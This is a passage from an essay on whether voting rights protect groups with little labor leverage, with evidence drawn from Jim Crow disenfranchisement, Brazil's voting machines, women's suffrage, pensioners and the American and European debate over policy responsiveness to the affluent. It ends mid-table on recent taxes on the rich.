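Black workers also had great difficulty using their labor as leverage. In November 1887, about 10,000 sugar workers in Louisiana, most of them Black, struck at harvest time, when the planters needed them most. The state sent in militia. White vigilantes then killed at least 30 people in Thibodaux, and the strike collapsed. Southern states also passed laws that made it harder for other employers to recruit farm workers, and they leased convicts to private companies.

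After disenfranchisement, Black workers could still leave, which protected them a little but did not make up for losing the vote. The economist Robert Margo, whom Naidu cites, found that counties provided some schooling for Black children because parents would otherwise move away. In 1910 North Carolina's school superintendent warned that cutting Black schooling further would drive away the best Black workers and cause "a complication of the labor problem".

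Supporters of the threat-based view can also cite this history. Federal soldiers and prosecutors had protected the Black vote, and Black men lost it when that force was gone. But in Acemoglu and Robinson's model the threat comes from the poor themselves, while here it came from a national government whose ruling party wanted Black support. That party stopped protecting Black voters in the South when it no longer needed them to win. For people who lose their jobs to machines, the Southern case suggests that powerful allies matter more than being useful to an employer.

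### Maryland's voters refused

Maryland had been a slave state, but it stayed in the Union, and its politics were more competitive than the Deep South's. Republicans, who depended heavily on Black voters, won the governorship in 1895 and control of both houses of the legislature by 1897. When Democrats returned to power, they tried to disenfranchise Black voters. Gray and Jenkins describe these attempts in detail in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2024).

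Maryland's Democrats began by changing the ballot. A 1901 law removed party emblems and grouped candidates by office. Republicans opened classes in every Baltimore precinct to teach Black men who could not read how to recognize the word "Republican", and they carried the city that May. A 1904 law for some counties removed even the party names. Despite the classes, turnout in presidential elections fell from around 85% of eligible voters to between 65% and the low 70s. White voters stayed away as well, so Democrats gained less than they had hoped.

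They then tried to amend the constitution, which required a majority of voters.

| Year | Who could have voted | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | Men who could explain a section of the state constitution, and men who could vote in 1869 and their descendants | 70,227 | 104,286 |
| 1909 | The 1869 voters, naturalized immigrants and the descendants of both; other men had to pass a written test or own $500 of property | 89,801 | 106,512 |
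| 1911 | All white men; Black men only if they had owned and paid tax on $500 of property for two years | 46,220 | 83,920 |

The 1905 proposal threatened the voting rights of white immigrants because their fathers could not have voted in Maryland in 1869. Black men made up about 20% of the electorate and these immigrants another 15%. If both groups voted against the amendment, its opponents needed less than a quarter of the remaining votes to defeat it. Republican leaders campaigned on the threat to immigrants, while Black churches, women's groups and newspapers organized Black voters.

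The 1909 version protected the immigrants and failed by a smaller margin. For 1911, Democrats planned to cancel every registration and let only white people register again, so that no Black man could vote on the amendment, according to WETA's *Will We Let the Ballot Be Taken From Us?* (2021). Even white supremacists farther south objected, because a law that openly defied the Fifteenth Amendment might prompt courts to act against their own more careful versions. The governor vetoed the registration law, and the 1911 amendment lost by the widest margin of the three.

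Black men in Maryland kept the vote because a strong party needed them, many white voters feared losing their own votes, and officials counted the ballots well enough for opponents of the disfranchising amendments to win. Maryland also had fewer plantations than the cotton states and a smaller share of Black voters, so planters had less to gain from disfranchisement and white politicians had less to fear from Black voters. Maryland's white voters were not much more tolerant than those elsewhere. They had returned the Democrats to power in 1899 after a campaign for white supremacy, and support for the amendments was strongest in counties with a white majority and a sizable Black minority.

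In 1910 Oklahoma voters approved a literacy test with a grandfather clause. The Supreme Court struck down the clause in 1915, and Democrats proposed a new version that instead exempted old soldiers and their descendants. Voters rejected it by 133,140 to 90,605 because this time Republicans had joined forces with the growing Socialist Party.

### The vote returns in 1965

Most Black Southerners regained the vote through federal enforcement. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 applied its strongest rules to places that had used a voting test and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted. It suspended literacy tests there and let the federal government send examiners to register people. Under a requirement called preclearance, those places also had to submit any new voting rule to the Attorney General, who had 60 days to object, or to a federal court in Washington. The Supreme Court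 upheld these powers in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). According to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, the share of Black adults registered to vote in Mississippi rose from about 7% before the Act to about 60% in 1967.

By then planters needed Black workers much less. Machines picked little of the South's cotton in 1950 and almost all of it by 1970, so Black Southerners won back the vote as their labor leverage over landowners disappeared. This is some of the best evidence that people can gain the vote even when the local elite doesn't need them. But Black Southerners did have power elsewhere. Millions had moved to Northern cities, where they worked in factories and both parties wanted their votes, and protests in the South had made the violence of local officials a national embarrassment.

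Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, finds that the Voting Rights Act led to about 25 years of competitive two-party politics in the South and to economic gains for white as well as Black Southerners.

### American voting rights in late 2026

The Supreme Court has since removed much of that federal protection. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), it struck down the formula that decided which places needed preclearance, because the formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Congress could write a new formula but has not, so states that once needed permission can now change their voting rules immediately, and people who object must sue afterwards. North Carolina passed a restrictive voting law within weeks of the decision. A federal appeals court struck it down only in 2016, finding that legislators had aimed it at Black voters.

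Voters could still sue under Section 2 of the Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Since 1982 they had been able to win by showing that a rule resulted in unequal opportunity, without proving that anyone intended it. In 2021 the Court made it harder to win such cases against rules on how people vote. On 29 April 2026 it did the same for challenges to electoral maps, ruling six to three in *Louisiana v. Callais*.

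Legislators can weaken a group's votes without taking them away by changing district maps. In a hypothetical state with six districts of 100 voters each, 200 of the 600 voters are Black, and most Black and white voters support opposing parties. If two districts have 60 Black voters each, Black voters can probably elect two members. If every district has about 33, they may elect none. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Undermines Black Political Participation in Devastating Ruling* (2026) describes how Southern states turned to methods like this after 1965.

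Louisiana, where about a third of people are Black, had made a second of its six districts majority-Black after losing a case under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court's majority held that the new map was unconstitutional because it relied too heavily on race. Section 2 remains law, but with a stricter standard of proof. Just Security's *Callais Kills Voting Rights Act* argues that it now bans little more than deliberate discrimination, which the Constitution already forbade. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the majority had completed the "demolition" of the Act, as NOTUS reported. PBS Wisconsin's *US Supreme Court ruling voids Black majority congressional district in Louisiana* predicted a larger effect in 2028 than in 2026, because most of the 2026 deadlines for candidates had already passed.

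Racial intent is hard to prove when race and party overlap. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts cannot strike down a district map for favoring a party. Since most Black voters in the South support Democrats, Republican legislators can break up a Black district and say they were targeting Democrats.

Recent laws in New Hampshire and Wyoming require new voters to show documents that prove their citizenship when they register. A similar Kansas rule, which took effect in 2013, blocked about 31,000 people, roughly one applicant in eight, before the courts ended it. Such laws do not mention race, and they affect anyone without a passport or birth certificate at hand.

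None of this is close to what happened in Louisiana after 1898. Literacy tests and poll taxes remain illegal, and Black Southerners still vote in large numbers. Gray and Jenkins, writing before *Callais*, thought comparisons with Jim Crow were misplaced. Jim Crow was the South's old system of segregation and disenfranchisement, while recent restrictions change turnout only slightly, though they add that small changes can decide close elections. But the federal government has lost its power to stop a discriminatory rule before it takes effect, and only Congress can restore it. Black voters therefore depend on protection from Congress, whose members increasingly win their seats in districts that state legislators can draw against Black voters.

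## What the vote has won for people with little economic power

Naidu's comparison of neighboring counties showed that Black children in the South lost teachers after their parents lost the vote. People who gain the vote may not benefit to the same degree, and their gains are hard to measure because groups often win the vote while they are also getting richer or finding stronger allies. In a natural experiment, a rule or an accident gives something to one group and not to a similar group, without either having chosen it, so researchers can compare the two almost as if they had assigned people to them by lot.

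### Brazil's voting machines

Poor Brazilians could vote by the mid-1980s, but many of their votes did not count. In 1998 a voter in the state of São Paulo had to choose one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature. Voters with paper ballots had to write a name or a five-digit number. Yet 23% of Brazilian adults could not read or write a simple note. Officials threw out about a quarter of the ballots as blank or invalid.

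The electoral authority then introduced a machine with a telephone-style keypad. It displayed the candidate's photograph and warned voters if the number they typed matched no candidate. The authority mainly wanted faster counts, and the head designer called the fall in invalid votes a surprise.

Brazil had too few electronic voting machines for every town in 1998, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. Towns just above and just below that line were otherwise much alike. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, found that about 78% of votes for the state legislature were valid just below the line and about 90% just above it. The gap did not exist in 1994, when every town used paper, or in 2002, when every town used machines. The machines raised the share of valid votes most in towns where many people could not read.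 They did not change turnout, so the new valid votes came from people who were already going to the polls.

To see whether policy changed, Fujiwara compared states where most voters lived in large towns, which got voting machines in 1998, with states where most lived in small towns, which got them in 2002. Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch to machines raises the share of a state's budget spent on health by 3.4 percentage points. The table applies this estimate to two imaginary states.

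| | State with 80% of voters in large towns | State with 20% of voters in large towns |
|---|---|---|
| Extra health share after the 1998 election | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Further rise after the 2002 election | 0.7 points | 2.7 points |

Real states followed this pattern. Health budgets grew faster in the states with large towns after 1998 and in the other states after 2002. Another cause, such as an economic boom, could explain this only if it had also shifted from the first group of states to the second at the same time.

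The 3.4-point increase was about a third of the average state's spending on health. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 points. The share of their babies with a low birth weight fell by half a point, from an average of 7.7%. Better-educated mothers, who rely less on public clinics, saw no similar change.

Brazil has only 27 states, and the estimated effect on prenatal visits could be due to chance. Total spending did not clearly rise. Most of the money for health came from cuts to the administration and planning budget, and Fujiwara could not tell whether those cuts hurt anyone.

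The machines also made it harder to cheat during the count. According to *Free or fair elections?*, another study of their introduction, people had been adding votes to the tally sheets after voting ended. Politicians may therefore have responded to a more honest count as well as to new voters, although Fujiwara found little evidence that fraud explained the rise in valid votes. Either way, the machines changed how many of poor Brazilians' votes counted without changing their jobs or their power to strike, which was no greater in a town of 40,600 voters than in one of 40,400.

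### Women's votes and children's deaths

American states gave women the vote at different times, and a constitutional amendment extended it to the remaining states in 1920. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, the economist Grant Miller (2008) tracked what happened in each state around the time of the change. According to Fujiwara, Miller found that health-related spending rose by 36% within a year and by 81% after five years.

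Much of the new public health spending that followed women's suffrage in the United States went to door-to-door hygiene campaigns. Miller estimated that suffrage reduced child mortality by 8 to 15%, or about 20,000 deaths a year nationwide. Only deaths from infectious diseases that cleanliness helps prevent fell. If general prosperity had been responsible, deaths from other causes should have fallen too.

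The evidence from women's suffrage is less clear-cut than Brazil's because male voters and legislators chose when to enfranchise women. A state whose politicians cared more about children might have both enfranchised women and raised spending for that reason. But spending jumped soon after the law changed, and many of the states that got women's suffrage in 1920 had refused it until then.

Most married women of the time did not work for wages, so they could not have struck for public health. Their husbands could strike, but they had been able to do so before 1920 too. Women's votes therefore seem to have added something that men's leverage had not provided.

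Congress also set up a program for mothers and infants with the Sheppard-Towner Act of 1921, but let it lapse in 1929. Historians often explain the lapse by saying that politicians had stopped expecting women to vote as a bloc. If so, new voters had the most influence while politicians were still unsure how they would vote.

### State money for Black counties

The Voting Rights Act ended literacy tests in seven Southern states. Between 1964 and 1968, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 34% to 57% in those states and from 60% to 71% in Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had not used the tests. In *Valuing the Vote*, Cascio and Washington (2012) asked whether state governments then sent more money to counties with many Black residents.

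Their method compares changes in state funding across counties and states. Suppose that in states with tests, state money per person grew by 70% in counties with many Black residents and by 50% in counties with few, a gap of 20 points. If the gap in the other states was 10 points, the end of the tests accounts for the remaining 10.

In states that had used literacy tests, each extra percentage point of Black residents brought a county about 0.43% more state money per person, on top of the change in states without tests. The average county in these states was 29% Black, so it gained about 12.4%. Almost three quarters of state grants to Southern localities were for schools, and the share of Black teenagers enrolled in school rose in the same places.

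White politicians made nearly all of these decisions. No Southern state had a Black governor in this period, and few legislators were Black. George Wallace, who had promised "segregation forever" on becoming governor of Alabama in 1963, said in 1971 that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. He had not needed Black votes to win in 1962, but by the 1970s he was courting them.

The result held up when Cascio and Washington looked only at states that had already closed most of the gap between Black and white schools. This makes it less likely that state officials raised spending in Black areas to protect white pupils from cuts when courts made schools integrate. Counties with a branch of the NAACP, the country's largest civil rights organization, also gained more money, which suggests that organizing helped, but accounting for these branches barely changed the estimated effect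 of ending the tests.

The figures cover whole counties, so they cannot show whose children the money reached. In the years they cover, state money moved towards Black voters even though cotton planters needed Black workers less and less. But Black Southerners still worked in other industries and paid taxes, and federal officials were protecting their right to vote.

### Swedish councils and town meetings

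After Sweden's suffrage reform, rural districts with more than 1,500 inhabitants had to elect a council, while smaller ones could keep the old town meeting, where residents voted on decisions in person. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation*, compared districts near that population threshold from 1919 to 1938 and concluded that elected councils spent 40 to 60% more on welfare for the poor than town meetings did.

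Some small districts had chosen a council without having to, so crossing the line changed the system in only about one district in six. Spending differed by roughly 10% between the two sides. If one district in six caused the whole difference, the effect in those districts must have been several times larger than 10%, and the estimate is scaled up accordingly. This scaling also makes the estimate sensitive to any other difference at the line. District officials could not easily have cheated to stay on one side, because the state church kept the population registers.

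Town meetings and elected councils gave everyone the same formal power. But only about 14% of eligible people took part in the town meeting votes that the minutes recorded, while more than half usually turned out for council elections. The chairman of the town meeting, often a local notable, set the agenda. Anyone could ask for a secret ballot, but many votes were open, and a farm laborer who lived on his employer's land would have had to raise his hand in front of his employer. Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom think these conditions let the local elite keep its actual power.

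Councils were not automatically free of elite control either. In about 19% of council elections, voters had only one party or list to choose from, and those councils spent much less on welfare.

The extra money went to unemployed people and their families, who were more likely to belong to unions and other associations. Old people, disabled people and widows received nothing extra, which seems to support the view that voters need some other power as well. But people who depended permanently on poor relief could not vote in Sweden until 1945, so many of those who missed out had neither an organization nor a vote. The Swedish figures cannot show which they needed more.

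### More tax revenue, but not clearly more equality

Studies of whole countries are less encouraging. Acemoglu and colleagues followed 184 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that democracy was associated with a long-run increase of about 16% in tax revenue as a share of national income, which would take a country from 20% to about 23%. They found no robust effect on inequality, and they did not claim to have measured democracy's causal effect.

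One explanation is that voters in the middle gain most. Where the middle class holds the deciding votes, it can tax both the rich and the poor and spend the money on itself. Acemoglu and colleagues found that taxes and inequality both tended to rise after democratization where the middle class was relatively well off. Inequality also rose where a few people owned most of the land, which they read as a sign that landowners had captured the new democracy.

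The single-country studies need not contradict this. Suppose a poor family earns 10 and a rich one 90, and a new clinic saves the poor family's baby. Their incomes are still 10 and 90, so measured income inequality does not change. Inequality statistics are also unreliable in many countries, and errors could hide a modest improvement.

Governments can also help the poor without giving them the vote, as Bismarck did. *Does Democratization Cause Redistribution?* (2021) compares the histories of Sweden and Brazil and concludes that democratization is neither necessary nor sufficient for redistributive reform, partly because undemocratic governments have made reforms when they expected unrest. The studies of Brazil's voting machines and the American South are better evidence that votes matter if there is no sign that unrest was growing fastest where the new voters lived.

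### Pensioners

Workers lose almost all their labor leverage when they retire, but they keep their votes, and most rich states pay more money to pensioners than to any other group. France spends about 14% of its national income on pensions. Pensioners also vote in large numbers. In the United States, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted in 2020, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24.

Politicians who threaten retirees' benefits often retreat quickly. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed sharp cuts in Social Security for Americans who retired early, and within days the Senate voted 96 to 0 for a resolution opposing the cuts. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government took a winter fuel payment of £200 to £300 a year away from about ten million pensioners. Labour did badly in local elections the following May, and in June the government restored the payment to everyone over pension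 age with an income of £35,000 or less, about three quarters of pensioners.

Someone who believes that votes need a threat behind them can answer that pensioners owe these benefits to the bargaining power their unions had while they were still working. In France, a three-week strike in 1995 forced the government to drop plans to make public employees work longer for a full pension. Many voters also regard pensions as deferred wages that retired people have already earned.

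Pressure from organised workers explains why pensions exist better than it explains why they have grown for people who had already retired. Since 2011 British governments have, with one exception, raised the basic state pension each year by whichever is highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%. Unions had lost about half their 1979 membership by then, and no strike preceded the promise. Parties made the promise to compete for older voters and then feared to withdraw it.

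When governments cut pensions, they tend to cut those of people still working more than those of retirees. In 1983 the United States Congress raised the full pension age from 65 to 67 in stages, but only for people who were then 45 or younger. People who had already retired lost much less, mainly through a six-month delay in an annual increase and a new tax on the benefits of richer pensioners. Workers lost more even though they could strike and pensioners could not. The change may have seemed fair because workers had decades to prepare, and few of them were likely to base their vote on something so far away. Close attention from voters seems to have protected benefits better than the ability to strike did.

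The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security turned older Americans into attentive voters by giving them an income, time away from work and something to defend. If she is right, a basic income that began before full automation could likewise turn its recipients into voters who defend it.

Pensioners have political support that people displaced by machines might lack. Nearly every worker has parents and expects to grow old, so voters who still have economic power want good pensions too. Workers would have a similar interest in supporting displaced people only if they expected to be displaced themselves.

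Greek pensioners lost badly although they could vote. Between 2010 and 2018 Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly to meet the conditions of emergency loans. In January 2015 voters elected a party that promised to end such policies, and 61% of voters in a July referendum rejected the lenders' terms. About a week later the government accepted a new loan agreement that included further savings on pensions. Greeks could vote out their own government but not the foreign governments that lent the money.

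### The French pension reform

Strikes failed to stop a rise in the French pension age in 2023, and a parliament that voters had since reshaped suspended it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | Unions hold fourteen national days of strikes and marches against raising the minimum pension age from 62 to 64 |
| March–April 2023 | The government uses a constitutional power to pass the reform without a vote on the final text in the National Assembly, survives a no-confidence motion by nine votes, and President Emmanuel Macron signs the law |
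| June–July 2024 | Macron calls early elections, and no party or alliance wins a majority |
| December 2024 | The Assembly brings down Michel Barnier's government, whose budget would have delayed the yearly rise in pensions |
| October 2025 | Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu offers to suspend the reform, most Socialists decline to vote against him, and he survives by eighteen votes |
| December 2025 | Parliament approves the suspension as part of the social security budget |

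The suspension of France's pension reform applies to pensions that start from September 2026. It lets people born in 1964 retire at 62 years and nine months instead of 63. Under the December 2025 law, the retirement age starts rising again in 2028 and reaches 64 for people born in 1969 instead of 1968. Opponents of the reform have won only a delay, and the reform's future depends heavily on the 2027 presidential election.

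Unions were still striking when Lecornu offered to suspend the pension reform, so strikes and protests may have influenced him. But the 2023 protests failed even though they were larger. The interior ministry counted about 1.28 million marchers on the biggest day of 2023 and only about half a million on 18 September 2025, before his offer. After the 2023 protests, the government had lost so many seats that it could not survive without the Socialists, who asked for the suspension.

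Strikes still contributed to the result. The marches of 2023 kept the reform unpopular, and parties that promised to repeal it won seats the following year. The workers who gained were close to retirement and also had some labor leverage of their own. In France, voters won part of what strikers could not, but both groups were pressing for the same thing.

The fall of French prime minister Michel Barnier is a closer test of what the vote can do for people without economic leverage. Pensioners could not have gone on strike over the plan to delay their pension increase, but opposition parties took up their cause, and pensions rose by the full 2.2% in January 2025. The parties had other reasons to remove him, so the outcome cannot be credited to pensioners alone.

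### Votes that add to leverage and votes that multiply it

Officials counted all these votes in states that still needed most of their citizens. This matters because votes might help a group by themselves, or they might only make its existing labor leverage more effective. In the first case, the group's benefits would depend on v + l, and in the second on v × l, where v is the share of its votes that count and l is its labor leverage, set to 1 for ordinary workers today.

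Suppose voting machines raise the strength of the vote, v, from 0.75 to 0.9 while workers' economic leverage, l, stays at 1. Benefits rise by 0.15 whether the vote works independently of that leverage or depends on it, so a study of the machines cannot distinguish the two cases. If l falls to zero, the same improvement in voting still adds 0.15 in the first case but adds nothing in the second.

The case of pensioners supports the first version, because they have kept large benefits with almost no leverage of their own. But they benefit from the leverage and money of the workers around them. Swedish districts were funded mainly by a local income tax and Brazilian states by a tax on goods and services, while French pensions still come largely from contributions on wages. If that money had to come from the owners of machines instead, voters might have as little power over those owners as Greek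 voters had over Greece's lenders.

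## How far elections restrain the rich today

People in rich democracies can still strike, and they still pay most of the taxes, so elections ought to restrain the rich better now than they would after full automation. But if the rich already get their way whenever the majority disagrees with them, there is little restraint left for automation to remove. Political scientists have tested this mainly by measuring responsiveness, which is how much policy changes when a given group's opinion changes. Much of their debate is about one American dataset.

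### Whose opinions predict American policy

The political scientist Martin Gilens and his assistants collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favored a particular change in federal policy. For each question they estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

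In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page also included the positions of interest groups. They combined the groups that *Fortune* had listed as the most powerful in Washington with ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying, and scored each proposal by how many of these groups supported or opposed it. They then used a regression to estimate how the chance of adoption changes with one group's support when the other groups' positions stay the same. A coefficient of zero means that a group's support makes no difference.

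| Whose position | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| People with middle incomes | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent people | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinions of middle-income people seem to matter a great deal when considered alone, but hardly at all once the regression controls for the opinions of affluent people and the positions of interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. The adoption rate stayed near 30% however many middle-income people were in favor.

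Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary Americans often get the policies they want, but mostly because affluent people want them too. Interest groups did little to represent the majority. Business groups tended slightly to oppose what middle-income people wanted. They also had nearly twice the estimated influence of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many business groups took part in each dispute.

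The regression explains only about 7% of the variation in which proposals succeeded, so it leaves out most of what decides whether a proposal becomes policy. Congress is also slow to change policy. Proposals that at least 80% of the public favored became policy only 43% of the time.

### Why groups that usually agree are hard to tell apart

Suppose the rich and the middle agree on 90 out of 100 proposals. A government that always obeyed one group would still please the other 90 times, so only the ten proposals they disagree on can show which group it obeys. Ten is a small sample. Even if the government settled each of them by tossing a coin, one group or the other would win at least seven about a third of the time.

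Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of middle-income and affluent people took the same side on 1,594 of 1,779 proposals (89.6%). On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and middle-income people 87 times (47%).

The affluent were more likely than the middle to get the changes they wanted. The government adopted 37% of the proposals that the affluent favored and the middle opposed, compared with 26% of those that the middle favored and the affluent opposed. Branham and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but only just. By a standard two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time.

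Not all of the affluent's victories moved policy to the right. For instance, they supported access to the abortion pill RU-486 when the middle opposed it. But the government adopted 15 conservative proposals that the affluent favored and the middle opposed, and no clearly conservative proposal that the middle favored and the affluent opposed. Branham and colleagues found that poor people did worse than either group, mostly because the other two groups blocked what they wanted.

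Counting wins this way doesn't measure how strongly each group feels. Even when majorities of both groups agreed, a proposal was about ten percentage points more likely to succeed if the affluent supported it more than the middle did. This helps explain why a regression shows the affluent dominating while a count of wins shows them only slightly ahead.

Omar Bashir, another critic, argued in 2015 that the regression could not reliably separate the two groups. He simulated a world in which middle-income people had considerable influence, with a coefficient of 0.41, and reported that the method still put it near zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir's own procedure had produced this result. Bashir had generated about 50,000 artificial data sets and kept only the 5% or so most like the real one, and in those the middle happened to have little influence. When Gilens removed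 that filter and another step that shrank the built-in effect, the method made the mistake less than 1% of the time.

Gilens's reply addresses the simulation but not Bashir's other points. Bashir had also found the same 47% win rate for the middle. He also noted that some disputes appear many times in the data. At least nine questions concern the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, so one decision by Congress counts as nine victories for the affluent. The 1,779 proposals therefore provide less evidence than they would if each concerned a separate dispute.

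### Two governments that would produce the same numbers

In earlier work, Gilens separated the groups differently, by looking only at proposals on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. On the 723 proposals where the affluent and the poor differed this much, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

Middle-income and affluent people can support policies at different rates and still agree on what the government should do. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), observed that the policies most popular with the middle are usually also the most popular with the affluent. Suppose three proposals have the support of 30%, 50% and 70% of the middle and 45%, 65% and 85% of the affluent. The gap is 15 points each time, but a government that adopted only the most popular proposal would choose the same one whichever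 group it consulted.

Eleven years later, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) identified a more serious problem with looking only at the gaps. Doing so can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that exists in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. The table gives invented numbers for four kinds of proposal.

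| Kind of proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent like it more, less popular | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Affluent like it more, more popular | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Poor like it more, less popular | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Poor like it more, more popular | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each pair, adoption rises by ten points when support among the poor rises by twenty. The government seems to ignore the poor when these proposals are sorted only by how much the poor support them, because they then succeed 35% of the time at every level of support.

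Two very different governments could each have produced exactly the four figures in the table's last column. One ignores the poor, and its chance of adopting a proposal is 10% plus half of the affluent's support. The other gives both groups' support equal weight, so its chance is 5% plus a quarter of each group's support, but it adds 10 percentage points whenever the affluent like the proposal more than the poor do.

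Enns found the same ambiguity in the real data. He built 1,000 artificial data sets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, but Gilens's method still gave coefficients of about zero for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's actual results. Enns then corrected the method for the paradox and applied it to data sets in which only the affluent had influence, and it wrongly gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31. He concluded that these data cannot show whether policy follows the poor, the affluent or both.

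That conclusion removes the best-known evidence that American governments ignore ordinary people, but it doesn't show that governments listen to them. The extra ten points also still need explaining, because something similar exists in the real data. Among proposals equally popular with the poor, the odds of adoption were about three times as high if the affluent liked the proposal more than the poor did. A proposal that otherwise had a 20% chance of adoption would have had about a 45% chance.

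Proposals succeed more often when the affluent support them more than the poor do, but Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting $700 million from Medicare, the health insurance program for older people. The proposal fits the pattern, yet most affluent people would have preferred it to fail. Such proposals may succeed because billionaires, businesses or politicians favor them, while the affluent merely lean the same way. In an exchange with Enns published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated ...”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman said that a higher chance of success for what the affluent prefer sounded close to the general understanding of Gilens's work. For ordinary people, the cause may matter less than the result, since proposals start at a disadvantage when ordinary people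 like them more than the affluent do.

Enns also compared the influence of the whole public with that of interest groups, whose positions differ enough from the public's to estimate their effects separately. The coefficients, which are on a different scale from the earlier figures, were 3.11 for the public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The gap between the public and business could be due to chance, but both clearly predicted policy. This is good evidence that public opinion matters, but it can't show that poorer people's opinions do, because the public includes the affluent.

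### The people these surveys miss

Gilens and Page put an affluent household's income at about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much between them. A household with that income is not part of an elite, and the teachers could not expect a senator to take their calls.

Gilens and Page argue that the affluent can stand in for the truly wealthy. On 13 questions in a 2011 survey, the views of the top 2% of earners correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and only 0.69 with those of the average respondent. If the views of the affluent only approximate those of the wealthy, the wealthy probably have more influence than the estimates show. Enns rejects this because no one has shown that billionaires agree with the middle nearly as much as people at the 90th percentile do. The top 2% are also mostly doctors, lawyers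 and managers, so even a perfect match with their views would not show what the owners of large companies want.

Survey questions also cover only issues that somebody has put on the agenda. One reader of Gelman's post suggested that a policy gets that far only if some faction of the richest 1% supports it. If so, the rich could disagree about every policy in the data and still have kept out whatever they all opposed. Gilens and Page think their questions cover more than the issues Congress takes seriously, but pollsters rarely ask about ideas that no politician has raised.

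### The same dispute in Europe

European studies can test whether private campaign money explains the American results, because parties in much of northern Europe depend on it far less. In *Not Just Money* (2021), Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer compared German survey responses from 1980 to 2013 with what parliament did. They found that policy followed the opinions of people with high incomes and professional jobs much more closely than those of poor people and manual workers. Schakel found a similar pattern in the Netherlands, as did Persson in Sweden in *Who Got What They Wanted?* If these findings are right, limits on donations alone would not make governments respond equally to rich and poor. Most members of parliament have degrees and professional backgrounds, and they may agree with people like themselves.

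Mathisen and colleagues combined evidence from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden to see whether it matters who governs. Left-wing governments were less biased towards the affluent on economic and welfare policy, but still biased. In the American data, too, Democratic leaders agreed with the middle more often than with the affluent. Voters can therefore reduce the bias by changing the government, which they could not do if the rich controlled every party.

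Enns's criticism applies to much of this work. He lists Schakel among the researchers who study only proposals with a gap in support, and Mathisen and colleagues among those who put the gap itself into the regression. Doing so adds no information. If adoption depends on

a + b × M + c × R,

where M and R are the shares of the middle and the rich who favor a proposal, it also equals

a + (b + c) × M + c × (R − M).

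The coefficient on the gap, R − M, is still c, which is just as hard to estimate when the two groups nearly always agree.

*The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2024) avoids some of these problems by using a simple count across many countries. It found that the rich have slightly more influence, which is close to what Branham and colleagues found in the United States. This suggests that the majority in most rich democracies still has some influence, though elections have not made influence equal.

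### What governments do with money

Mads Elkjær and Torben Iversen, who studied taxes and spending instead of opinions, reported in 2020 that fiscal policy in rich democracies largely serves the economic interests of the middle class, and that the middle class has kept this power even as pre-tax incomes became more unequal. They found little sign that the rich influenced redistribution beyond what their parties' share in governing coalitions would explain, or that mobile capital constrained governments.

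Their finding and the opinion studies can both be right, because existing tax laws redistribute more as the rich earn more, without any new decision. Suppose a country has three people, who earn 150, 90 and 60. A 30% tax raises 90, and each person gets back 30 in benefits and services. The middle earner pays 27 and receives 30, a gain of 3. If the richest person's income later rises to 240 and the others' incomes stay the same, the same tax raises 117, each person gets back 39, and the middle earner gains 12.

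The rich person's income after tax and benefits has risen by more than half, from 135 to 207, while the middle person's has risen by about a tenth, from 93 to 102. Someone who studies budgets would still say that the middle class has held its own, since it gains four times as much from the state. If most people had wanted to raise the tax to 40%, the rich had objected, and parliament had refused, someone who compares opinions with decisions would count the refusal as a win for the rich.

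Under full automation, the old law would matter less than whether the rich could refuse a vote for a new one. If the rich person earned the whole 390 and the others earned nothing, the 30% tax would still give each of the others 39, enough to keep them from starving. But the person in the middle would drop from 102 to 39, and only a new law could make up the difference. Elkjær and Iversen's evidence shows that voters can defend and gradually extend an existing bargain. It is less informative about whether they could win a much larger one from people who would lose a great deal by it.

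### Taxes on the rich since 2020

Recent fights over taxing the rich allow a more direct test, since here the majority and the very rich often do want different things.

| Place and year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, 2020–2022 | Extra 3.5% tax on high incomes | Voters approved it, and a state court struck it down |
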